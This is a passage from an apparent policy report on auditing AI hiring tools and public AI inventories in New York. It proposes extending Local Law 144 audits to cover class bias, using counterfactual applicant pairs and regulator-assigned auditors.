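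pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, and the researchers fear that their results will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider a right of access for researchers, like the one that EU law already imposes on very large online platforms. For routine audits, a regulator could license auditors and assign them, with employers paying into a common fund. That would be slower and more bureaucratic than letting employers choose, but it would remove the incentive to hire whoever is most lenient. The EU's conformity assessment is weaker than New York's rule on this point, because providers of hiring systems assess themselves.

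### Systems that nobody has listed

Outsiders can ask for an audit only if they know a system exists. Public inventories are meant to make these systems known, but agencies usually write their own entries. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City still had no complete inventory of its AI in April 2026, three years after the Comptroller first criticised it. City agencies decided which tools to report, and some risk assessments were voluntary.

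The city says its latest annual list, from March 2026, includes a record number of tools. That could mean better reporting, more use of AI or both. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability will assess the tools and take complaints from the public. The office was due by June, but by September the city had announced only that the budget included six posts for it.

New York State has passed a law requiring its agencies to disclose their AI tools for a public inventory. However, according to Public Personnel Law's *New York State needs better oversight* (2025), an audit found that the agencies had no specific procedures for testing whether their systems were accurate and fair. A list without test results can falsely reassure people. For example, the Dutch register's entry for Amsterdam's Smart Check still includes a claim of fairness that the system's pilot did not support.

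A regulator could compare inventories with purchasing records, since an agency that forgets to list a model has probably paid for it. This would miss free chatbots that staff use on their own.

### What an audit rule for class would need

Local Law 144 does not cover class, and extending its method to class would require new data. Calculating an impact ratio requires knowing each applicant's group, and employers hold almost no data on class. They could use a voluntary survey, separate from the application, to ask what job the main earner in the household did when the applicant was 14. Many people would not answer, so the auditor would have to report a range, as for race. Using the average income in each applicant's postcode instead would cover nearly everyone but misclassify many.

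Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem because the auditor decides which signs of class appear in the files. They should therefore be the core of the rule, with data on real applicants as a supplement. The table compares the present law with a version that could detect class bias:

| | Local Law 144 | A rule that covers class |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Scores and rankings that outweigh every other factor | Anything staff rely on to decide, including summaries |
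| Groups | Sex and race | Class as well, and its combinations with sex and race |
| Tests | Impact ratios | Impact ratios, plus pairs that vary postcode, job gaps, schools and dialect |
| Results | Jobs and employers merged | Each job, or jobs with identical settings, at the real cut-off |
| Missing data | A count of unknown applicants | The range of results they could produce |
| Standard | None | A limit set in advance, and evidence for any sign of class that changes decisions |
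| Auditor | Chosen by the employer or vendor | Assigned by the regulator |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | A full report in a public register that keeps old versions |

The standard would be the hardest part to agree on. A four-fifths rule for class would be awkward, because class has no fixed categories and some signs of it are relevant to some decisions. The standard could instead limit how many decisions may change when only a sign of class changes. If a system exceeded that limit, the employer would have to show that the sign predicts performance in that job or stop the system from using it.

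Employers would object to the cost and to publishing evidence that rejected applicants could use against them. Dividing the tests between vendor and employer would lower the cost. The fear of lawsuits is harder to remove, but a legislature could give employers a short period to correct a gap before the report becomes public. Applicants rejected in the meantime should still be able to sue.

New York City may already have the power to add tests for class through its rules, without a new law, because Local Law 144 states that an audit "shall include but not be limited to" the tests for sex and race. Employers would probably challenge such a rule in court. Extending audits to lenders or benefits offices would require new legislation, because the law applies only to hiring and promotion.
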